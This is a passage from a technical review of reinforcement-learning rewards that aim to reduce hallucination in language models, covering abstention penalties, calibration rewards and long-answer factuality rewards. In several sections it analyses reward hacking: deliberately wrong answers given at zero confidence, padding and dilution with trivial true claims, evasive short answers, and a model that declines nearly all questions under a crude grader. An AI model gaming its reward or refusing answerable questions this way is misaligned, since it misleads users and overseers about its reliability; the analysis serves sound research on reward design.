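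A more serious objection is that many errors aren't guesses. Hu, Tong and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this sort, the error rate was 3.6% for a Gemini model, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These questions don't require obscure facts, so the model has no missing knowledge to report. Credit for "I don't know" can help only if the model has some signal that its answer may be wrong.

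### How large the penalty should be

Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-k$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - k(1-p) = (1+k)\,p - k$$

This is above 0, the reward for abstaining, if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, answering has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty if the chance of being right is above one half. With $k = 0$, which is right/wrong grading, it always does. A developer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold $t$ can set $k = t/(1-t)$, which gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose the same formula but mistakenly give the penalty for 0.75 as 2.

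The rewards in different papers look less alike than they are. Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which response pays best. In GRPO, which standardizes the rewards within each group, it doesn't even change the advantages. After shifting and scaling, only $k$ is left:

| Reward | Right / declined / wrong | $k$ | Answering pays if $p$ is above |
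|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Kang and colleagues, PPO | 2 / 0 / −3 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| KnowRL, answer score | 2 / 1 / −1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state the threshold and the penalty in every question. Some school and university entrance exams, such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have told students that wrong answers lose points. If a test doesn't state its penalty, no single model can do best at every penalty, because higher penalties favor more cautious models. If the question states the threshold, one model can adapt to each threshold, and an examiner can check this by comparing its error rates at different thresholds. TruthRL's prompt, by contrast, tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain but gives no number, so training builds one fixed threshold into the model.

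### TruthRL

In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to make models refuse questions outside their knowledge, a method they named reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). Wei and colleagues ran RLKF as a baseline for TruthRL, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the models had access to retrieved documents. The average hallucination rate over four sets of factual questions was 54.1% before training, 35.4% with RLKF and 18.8% with TruthRL. The TruthRL team ran the competing method itself, so the results may somewhat overstate TruthRL's advantage.

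TruthRL is GRPO with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Wei and colleagues trained it on CRAG questions, with up to 50 web pages for each, and had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compare every answer with a reference answer. Two groups of four sampled answers, each with one abstention (reward 0), show what the reward does:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1, −1 | −0.25 | 0.83 | 1.51, **0.30**, −0.90, −0.90 |
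| 1, 1, −1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.90, 0.90, −1.51, **−0.30** |

When one answer is right and two are wrong, the abstention has an advantage of +0.30 and becomes more likely. Replacing one of the wrong answers with a right one changes that advantage to −0.30, so the abstention becomes less likely.

This differs from the paper's own account. Wei and colleagues label every group that contains an abstention and at least one right answer "anti-abstention", and say that such groups penalize abstaining. The first group in the table is a counterexample. In a group of $G$ answers with $c$ right, $w$ wrong and a standard deviation of $s$, the advantage of an abstention is

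$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0 - (c - kw)/G}{s} = \frac{kw - c}{G\,s}$$

This is positive whenever right answers make up less than $k/(1+k)$ of the attempts. GRPO therefore applies the threshold rule from the previous section, using the group's success rate as its estimate of $p$. Wei and colleagues found that abstentions became rarer in their "anti-abstention" groups as training went on, but this doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because they averaged over all such groups, including those where right answers outnumber wrong ones.

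A small group gives a rough estimate of $p$, the probability that an attempt is correct. If $p$ is 0.6 and the group contains four attempts, wrong answers will outnumber right ones about 18% of the time, and the update will then favor abstaining on a question the model should answer. Over many groups, updates that favor answering outweigh these.

The reward matters most when no answer in the group is correct. If one abstention scores 0 and three wrong answers score −1, the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73. A right/wrong reward would score all four the same, so the model would learn nothing from them. The model still has to say "I don't know" sometimes for the abstention reward to work, which is why Goldberg and Schulman suggested starting with supervised examples. Wei and colleagues relied on the prompt instead, and the Llama model already declined 7.7% of CRAG questions before training.

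### Changing one part at a time

Replacing the three-way reward with a right/wrong one raised the average hallucination rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with documents from 18.8% to 47.7%. The increase was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, where the rate rose from 15.9% to 73.7%. The right/wrong reward still reduced hallucination compared with the untrained model's 54.1%, whereas without documents it had increased it. With documents, the model could turn more of its wrong answers into right ones.

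Wei and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward for questions that lay outside the model's knowledge. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question, and if none was right, they set the reward to +1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response. This lowered the average hallucination rate with the right/wrong reward to 38.3%, but didn't lower it with the three-way reward (18.9%). They attribute this to labels made before training becoming outdated as the model changes, a weakness that R-Tuning's labels share.

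Another set of runs varied only the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when $2p - 1 > a$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. The threshold for answering is therefore $p = (1+a)/2$. The results are for CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
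|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model responded to the threshold roughly as it should. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions by 8.6 points and reduced correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. So about 13% of the answers given up in the first step would have been correct, and about 63% in the second. The rule predicts 25–50% for the first step and 50–75% for the second. The observed percentages come from net differences between separate training runs, so they can be expected to match the predictions only roughly.

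Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance, largely because they measure truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the average neutral reward. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, the scores would be −23.0, −1.6 and +3.1 from top to bottom, and the reward of +0.5 would score highest. The appropriate reward depends on how much harm errors do in the intended use, which experiments on CRAG cannot determine.

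The worst failure occurred when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based program. The trained model then hallucinated on 3.6% of CRAG questions, answered none correctly and declined the other 96.4%. The researchers attribute this to the cruder training signal, and the threshold rule suggests how it could happen. Suppose the program accepts only a fraction $v$ of right answers because the rest are worded differently from the reference. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then marked right with probability $pv$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if $pv > 0.5$. If $v$ is below 0.5, abstaining has the higher expected reward even when the model is certain to be right.

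A rule-based grader could easily reject a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is that she has never won it but has been nominated twice, and the model answers 0. The language model used as the grader accepted this answer, but a program looking for matching text would reject it. With a right/wrong reward, rejecting correct answers slows training. If abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer, it can also lead the model to stop answering questions.

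With the better verifier, the TruthRL model abstained selectively. It declined 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, compared with 24.0% of the whole test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems it had not trained on, it declined only 2.7%. The result doesn't seem to depend on which model judges the answers. When two other language models did so, the hallucination rates on CRAG were 20.2% and 18.2%, close to the original 19.4%. The benefit was smaller for a stronger starting model. TruthRL lowered the hallucination rate on CRAG from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and from 45.4% to 16.2% for the 3B version.

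### Rewards for stated confidence

A TruthRL model can only answer or abstain, so it gives an answer with a 55% chance of being right just as plainly as one with a 99% chance. The alternative is to train the model to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right.

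Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. They call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

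$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the average reward is highest when $q = p$ and falls by the square of any error in the stated confidence. The highest value is $p^2$, so an answer more likely to be correct still gets a higher reward. If a model states its confidence honestly, it gets an average reward of 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. Claiming certainty about the first answer would lower its average reward to 0.20.

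One drawback is that the reward does little to improve poor answers. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A right/wrong reward would add 0.1 in both cases.

### Wrong on purpose

If the reward leaves out the first $c$ and measures only calibration, a model can maximize it by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. The reward is then $-(q-c)^2$, which averages $-p(1-p)$ when the model's reported confidence equals $p$, its chance of being right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it names Bell as the developer of the first practical telephone. With a confidence of 0.6, its average reward is −0.24. If it answers "Napoleon" with a confidence of 0, its reward is exactly 0, the highest possible.

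The reward for a right answer, $\lambda$, removes this loophole only if it is at least 1, the value RLCR uses. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $\lambda p - p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ over the whole range only if $\lambda \geq 1$.

Damani and colleagues also show that the trick doesn't work for every measure of calibration. The logarithmic score gives $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Its average is also highest at $q = p$, but it has no lower limit. With an extra reward of 1 for a right answer, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, averages $0.5 + \log 0.5 = -0.19$, while "Napoleon" at zero confidence still gets 0. An answer needs about a 65% chance of being right before it scores better on average than a deliberate mistake. A larger reward for right answers lowers that figure,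 but never to zero.

SaySelf (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines supervised fine-tuning with PPO. According to Wei and colleagues, its reward is $1 - 2(c-q)^2$, which depends only on how closely the model's stated confidence matches whether its answer is correct. A model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, and honestly reports 60% confidence, earns 0.52 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence earns 1. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular might exploit this. The warning is reasonable, but a model that starts out trying to answer correctly may never discover this strategy.

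Damani and colleagues extend the warning to *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), though it seems misplaced there. *Rewarding Doubt* does use the logarithmic score with no reward for a right answer. But the model first writes its answer, which then becomes a fixed part of the prompt, and PPO rewards only the confidence that follows. Because no update rewards the choice of answer, the model gains nothing by giving a bad one. The drawback is that this training doesn't reward better answers either.

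The logarithmic score also penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. For a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic one. At a confidence of 1 the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when they compute the reward.

### Results for stated confidence

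Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. For a third of the questions, they had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they had removed both, so the model often had good reason to be uncertain. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers. They also tested the model on six other datasets, which include trivia, science and mathematics.

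| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE | Six other sets: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

In both columns, the ECE of the model trained with a right/wrong reward equals its error rate, as it would if the model claimed to be certain every time. That model was not trained to state its confidence, so it is fairer to compare RLCR with the third row, where a second model of the same size learned to predict whether each answer was right. RLCR did slightly better than this classifier and needed only one model instead of two. After training on mathematics problems, RLCR and the classifier tied on mathematics at 0.10, and RLCR did better on other subjects (0.25 against 0.33).

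Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyze uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model with the right/wrong reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its output by more than half.

An average gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar test sets is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that when the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1. But when they sampled several answers and weighted each vote by its confidence, the result was more accurate than a plain majority vote.

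Rewarding Doubt trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model answered 63% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. Estimating confidence from the agreement among several sampled answers lowered the ECE to 0.11, but this requires answering every question several times. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improved calibration, including on tasks the model had not trained on.

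A long answer needs more than one confidence score, since a biography may have the right birthplace and the wrong year. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to add a score to each statement as it writes. On three sets of long-answer questions, the trained models were better calibrated and 20 times faster than methods that compare repeated samples. Unlike a refusal to write the biography, these scores could show a reader which date to look up.

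### A calibrated model can still state falsehoods

Wei and colleagues object that a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still hallucinate on questions beyond its knowledge. They are right if hallucinations are counted in the usual way, as wrong answers. The model trained with RLCR answered 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions wrongly, compared with 37.0% for the model trained with the right/wrong reward. RLCR also keeps the incentive to guess. If the grader treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer with zero confidence, it earns 0, while a guess with probability $p$ of being right, given with confidence $p$, earns $p^2$ on average, which is more than 0 for any $p$ above 0.

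But the usual count ignores the stated confidence, even though a model that answers "March 7, with 0.3% confidence" is not presenting the date as fact. The confidence figure doesn't help, however, if a reader overlooks it or a program passes on the answer without it.

A developer can also use the model's confidence to decide when it abstains, by showing an answer only if its confidence is above $k/(1+k)$. The same model could then serve a quiz game with a threshold of 0.3 and a medical service with a threshold of 0.9, whereas TruthRL would need a new training run for each threshold.

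For this to work, right answers must get higher confidence than wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.62 for every answer has an ECE of zero, but any threshold would either accept all its answers or block them all. Damani and colleagues measured this separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.69 for RLCR on HotpotQA. The probabilities that the right/wrong model gave to the tokens of its answers scored slightly higher there (0.72) but lower on the other test sets (0.60, against 0.68 for RLCR). At these values, any threshold would let through many errors or block many right answers.

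Wei and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, but they compared only the reward formulas and did not test the approaches against each other. A fair test would have the RLCR model decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, set the threshold so that both models decline equally often, and compare how many wrong answers each gives.

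## Rewards for long answers checked against sources

A short answer is right, wrong or withheld, so its reward needs only three values. A long answer may contain forty claims, some true and some false, and the reward has to combine them into one number. If the formula is simple, a model can score well by writing less, padding the answer with safe facts or changing the subject. The rewards that researchers have proposed since 2025 differ mainly in which of these tactics they prevent.

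### Precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats reference}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims that VeriScore finds in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those claims that web search results support. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. An output in the wrong format gets −1.

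The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The added 1 also lowers the score of very short answers. A single correct claim earns 0.50, five earn 0.83 and forty earn 0.98.

Precision still favors short answers, so the second term rewards supported claims. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first five add 0.18 to the reward, while going from 35 to 40 adds only 0.013.

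A model can satisfy both terms by writing about something other than what was asked. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever the question. They saw a milder version in an early experiment when they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to prevent this by adding $\mu$ to the reward if a judge model rates the answer above a reference answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that training started from, both writes the reference answer and acts as the judge. This avoids running another model, but an 8B model is not an especially capable judge, and the researchers did not try a stronger one.

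The formula also sets how sure a model should be before it adds a claim. If the next claim has probability $p$ of being supported, adding it changes the average reward by

$$\frac{p(T+1)-F}{(T+1)(T+2)} + \lambda\, p \log\frac{F+2}{F+1}$$

For an answer with 32 supported claims out of 40, this is positive when $p$ is above 0.78 if $\lambda$ is 0, and when $p$ is above 0.69 if $\lambda$ is 0.1. The detail weight therefore sets the threshold for making a claim, as the penalty for wrong answers does in the rewards for short questions.

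Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers to 3,000 questions. To obtain those answers, they showed the model two worked examples of careful reasoning. In one, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the reasoning leaves unclear whether two or six people died at an earlier protest, so the final answer says that the police killed "several people". The model had therefore seen doubtful details left out before it was rewarded for leaving them out.

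### What each term contributed

Online training then used about 4,000 other questions, with four sampled answers to each. In the results below, precision is a percentage, and the win rate is how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Llama model.

| Test set | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
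| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory, hard questions | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose by 19 points or more on every set. The gain in detail varied much more between sets. About 42% of it came from Factory, the one set on which the judge preferred the original model. The number of supported claims barely changed on LongFact and FAVA. On biographies, more than half of the trained model's claims still lacked support.

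These results come from a model trained with $\lambda = 0$, so the detail term did not affect them. The researchers tested other combinations separately. The figures below are averages over the six sets.

| Reward terms | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
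| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision reward, the number of supported claims in these answers rose from 23.5 to 30.0, while the total number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40. The added 1 in the denominator may have helped preserve correct facts. However, the reward hurt the win rate, which fell to 43.5%.

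Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the highest precision and more supported claims than the precision reward alone, but also the worst win rate. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had filled them with general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the relevance term restored the win rate, though precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision reward alone. With relevance included and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate fell below 50% again.

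### Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The training questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each question, the researchers used the stored answer as a Google query and saved up to ten web pages, discarding questions with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and a verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads them alongside the whole answer from the model being trained. The researchers instructed the verifier not to count omissions as errors and to accept information missing from the documents unless the documents contradict it.

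Suppose answer A makes 5 claims, all correct, and answer B makes 40, of which 32 are correct. The relevance judge rates them equally, and the documents contradict at least one of B's 8 false claims.

| Reward | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Precision alone, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.83 | 0.78 |
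| Binary RAR | 1 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, B scores $32/41 + 0.1 \log 33 = 0.78 + 0.35 = 1.13$, and A scores $5/6 + 0.1 \log 6 = 0.83 + 0.18 = 1.01$. B overtakes A when the detail weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.03, so with the main model's setting of $\lambda = 0$, both methods rank A first. But if the judge finds B better than the reference and A worse, B gains 0.1 for relevance and wins by 0.88 to 0.83. Which answer is better depends on the reader, because B offers 27 more true facts but doesn't mark its eight false ones.

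The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The table gives average hallucination rates on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference system's, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality score from a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
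| VeriScore precision | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. The judge's scores seem to have depended mainly on thoroughness, since correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Binary RAR gave the lowest hallucination rates and barely changed the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score. The unadjusted score went from 59.4 to 59.3.

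On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per biography. This is the best evidence for the method, because a model that had only learned to stop earlier would have lost more correct claims.

Binary RAR's advantage over rewards with partial credit is less certain. The VeriScore reward in this comparison had no relevance term, so the result doesn't show that Binary RAR beats the full method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who had also found that precision alone lowers the win rate. On WildHallucinations, the other set of long answers, the two rewards were nearly tied, with hallucination rates of 29.2% and 29.5%. The VeriScore run was also shorter, at 1,000 steps instead of about 2,000, because its scores on general tests were falling. The researchers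 stopped a run when any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, then reported the same tests as evidence that the model had kept its skills. This probably makes the losses look smaller than they would on new tests.

Further experiments tested other rewards. A yes-or-no version of VeriScore, with a cutoff at 0.5, was still sensitive to writing style and lowered the AlpacaEval score. Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted led the model to write correct but less relevant statements. When the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the styles that the verifier scored higher. Neither the binary scale nor the contradiction check was enough alone. Binary RAR uses both and gives the whole answer a single verdict, so the model can't make up for a false claim by adding true ones.

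### What a contradiction check misses

Binary RAR gives no extra reward for including more information. An answer with no definite claims can't contradict the sources, so it earns 1, the same as a detailed answer with no errors. Each added claim can only lower the expected reward. If every claim independently has a 98% chance of passing, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with forty passes 45% of the time.

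The same holds for short answers. A right answer and an abstention both earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0, so answering never has a higher expected reward than declining, however likely the model is to be right. In the formula for the answering threshold, this corresponds to an infinite penalty. The trained model nevertheless declined only 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Correct answers fell from about 20% of the questions to 18%, and wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%.

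Something other than the reward must be preserving the answers, and Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal model under this penalty is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. With $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is $e^{1000}$ for a passing answer and 1 for a failing one. The optimal model therefore almost never gives a failing answer, and its passing answers have the same relative probabilities as in the starting model.

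Suppose the starting model evades a question 2% of the time and writes a full answer 98% of the time. If one full answer in ten passes, 100 attempts yield 9.8 passing full answers and 2 evasions on average, and the ideal trained model evades 17% of the time. If only one in a hundred passes, it evades 67% of the time. Evasion would therefore increase mostly on questions where the model can rarely write a full answer that passes, which is what a developer would want.

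In actual training, the model in the ablation learned to write brief, uninformative answers when $\beta = 0.001$, and its AlpacaEval score fell. This didn't happen when $\beta = 0.003$. The formula predicts almost no difference between these values, since both multiply the weight of passing answers by an enormous factor, so the problem must lie in how training approaches the optimum. Presumably, an update that makes one short answer more likely makes short answers in general more likely, and a stronger penalty limits this drift. A safe value may also depend on the model, because the main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for the 4B version. A developer who adopts the method should therefore monitor the length and content of answers during training as well as the reward.

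The other gap is that an invented claim passes if no document contradicts it. For example, web pages about a little-known botanist probably won't contradict a made-up statement that she kept bees. Song and colleagues' annotators found that such claims are common. VeriScore counts them against an answer, but Binary RAR doesn't. Collecting the documents in advance widens the gap, because the search started from another model's answer and may not cover what the trained model writes about.

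The biography results suggest that the model did not exploit this much. The test counted a claim as wrong unless the evidence supported it, so uncheckable inventions should have kept the count high, but unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. Ignoring inconclusive evidence also helps when a search returns only irrelevant pages. In that case, VeriScore penalizes every claim it can't confirm, including the true ones, whereas Binary RAR gives all the answers in the group the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

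With all-or-nothing scoring, the model also learns little from hard questions. If an answer has forty claims and each has a 90% chance of passing, only 1.5% of answers pass. About nine in ten groups of eight answers then contain no passing answer, and the model learns nothing from those groups because an answer with one error scores the same as an answer with twenty. Partial credit would give the answer with one error a higher score.

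### Padding and caution in medical answers

In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe similar shortcuts in a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. They had trained the previous version with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Once the model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, and these were more often false.

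The obvious correction is to subtract the share of false claims from the rubric score. Dou and colleagues identify two ways a model can exploit this penalty. The first is dilution, in which the model adds true but trivial statements to lower the share of false ones. If an answer has 4 false claims out of 20, adding 20 such statements cuts the penalty from 0.20 to 0.10 without correcting anything. The second is conservatism, in which the model avoids penalties by writing shorter answers and stops attempting complex reasoning.

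Against dilution, they group claims with the same meaning and keep one from each group, so repeating a fact in other words gains nothing. They then weight each remaining claim $k$ by $w_k$, its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_K e_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds the claim false or can't settle it, and 0 if it finds support. (The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The weights are meant to make errors in a diagnosis count for more than errors in side remarks. But similarity to a sentence isn't the same as medical importance. "Drink plenty of water", standing as a sentence of its own, would get a weight close to 1. By this formula, twenty different trivial facts would still dilute an error.

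Against conservatism, the penalty applies fully only to answers that already meet most of the rubric. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right) R_{\text{fact}}$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At a rubric score of 0.75 the penalty has less than 1% of its full weight, at 0.85 it has half, and at 0.95 it has more than 99%. The idea is to let the model learn medicine before punishing its mistakes.

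The sliding weight can lower an answer's total score even as its rubric score improves. If 20% of an answer's weighted claims fail, a rubric score of 0.80 gives a total of 0.78, but a rubric score of 0.90 gives a total of 0.72. This can happen whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims fail. It is probably a minor problem for Baichuan-M3, whose average failure rate is lower, but a developer who copied the formula for a less accurate model could reward it for meeting fewer criteria.

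The method roughly halved the error rate in Dou and colleagues' own evaluation. The two right-hand columns give shares of claims.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by about one point. In a separate run, a fixed penalty lowered hallucination about as much but caused a severe drop in the HealthBench score, which supports the claim about conservatism. With no penalty, the score rose slightly and the hallucination rate climbed to about 8%.

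Dou and colleagues also asked the trained model directly about the claims in its answers. For 44.9% of the refuted claims, the model's direct response agreed with the false claim, so the answer reflected a mistaken belief. This share was higher than before training with the factuality reward. They conclude that the remaining hallucinations are predominantly "honest errors", but fewer than half of the refuted claims fit that description. The others at least partly conflicted with the model's direct responses.

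### Rewards built from the model's own knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu wanted a reward that needs no search during training. Their framework, KLCF, presented in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares the model's output with what its pre-trained version could produce.

Before reinforcement learning begins, KLCF samples eight answers to each question from the pre-trained model, splits them into claims and checks each claim against a copy of Wikipedia. It removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, which leaves a checklist of about eleven facts per question. It also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model that estimates how likely a claim is to be true. KLCF therefore uses an external source only during this preparation.

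During training, a second small model marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The factual part of the reward is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot \frac{C}{C+D+M} + \tfrac14 \cdot \frac{C}{C+D} + \tfrac12\, s$$

where $C$, $D$ and $M$ are the numbers of consistent, contradicted and missing items, and $s$ is the average truth score of all the claims in the answer. Suppose an answer gets six of eleven items right, contradicts one and omits four, and its claims have an average truth score of 0.8. It earns $0.14 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.75$. An evasive answer with no claims earns 0, where Binary RAR would give it full marks. Smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length complete the reward.

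Li and colleagues varied the reward weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki consists of questions about Wikipedia articles, and recall on it is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The win rate is measured against the untrained model.

| Weights: checklist recall / checklist precision / truth score | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
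| No training | 46.8 | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 65.5% |
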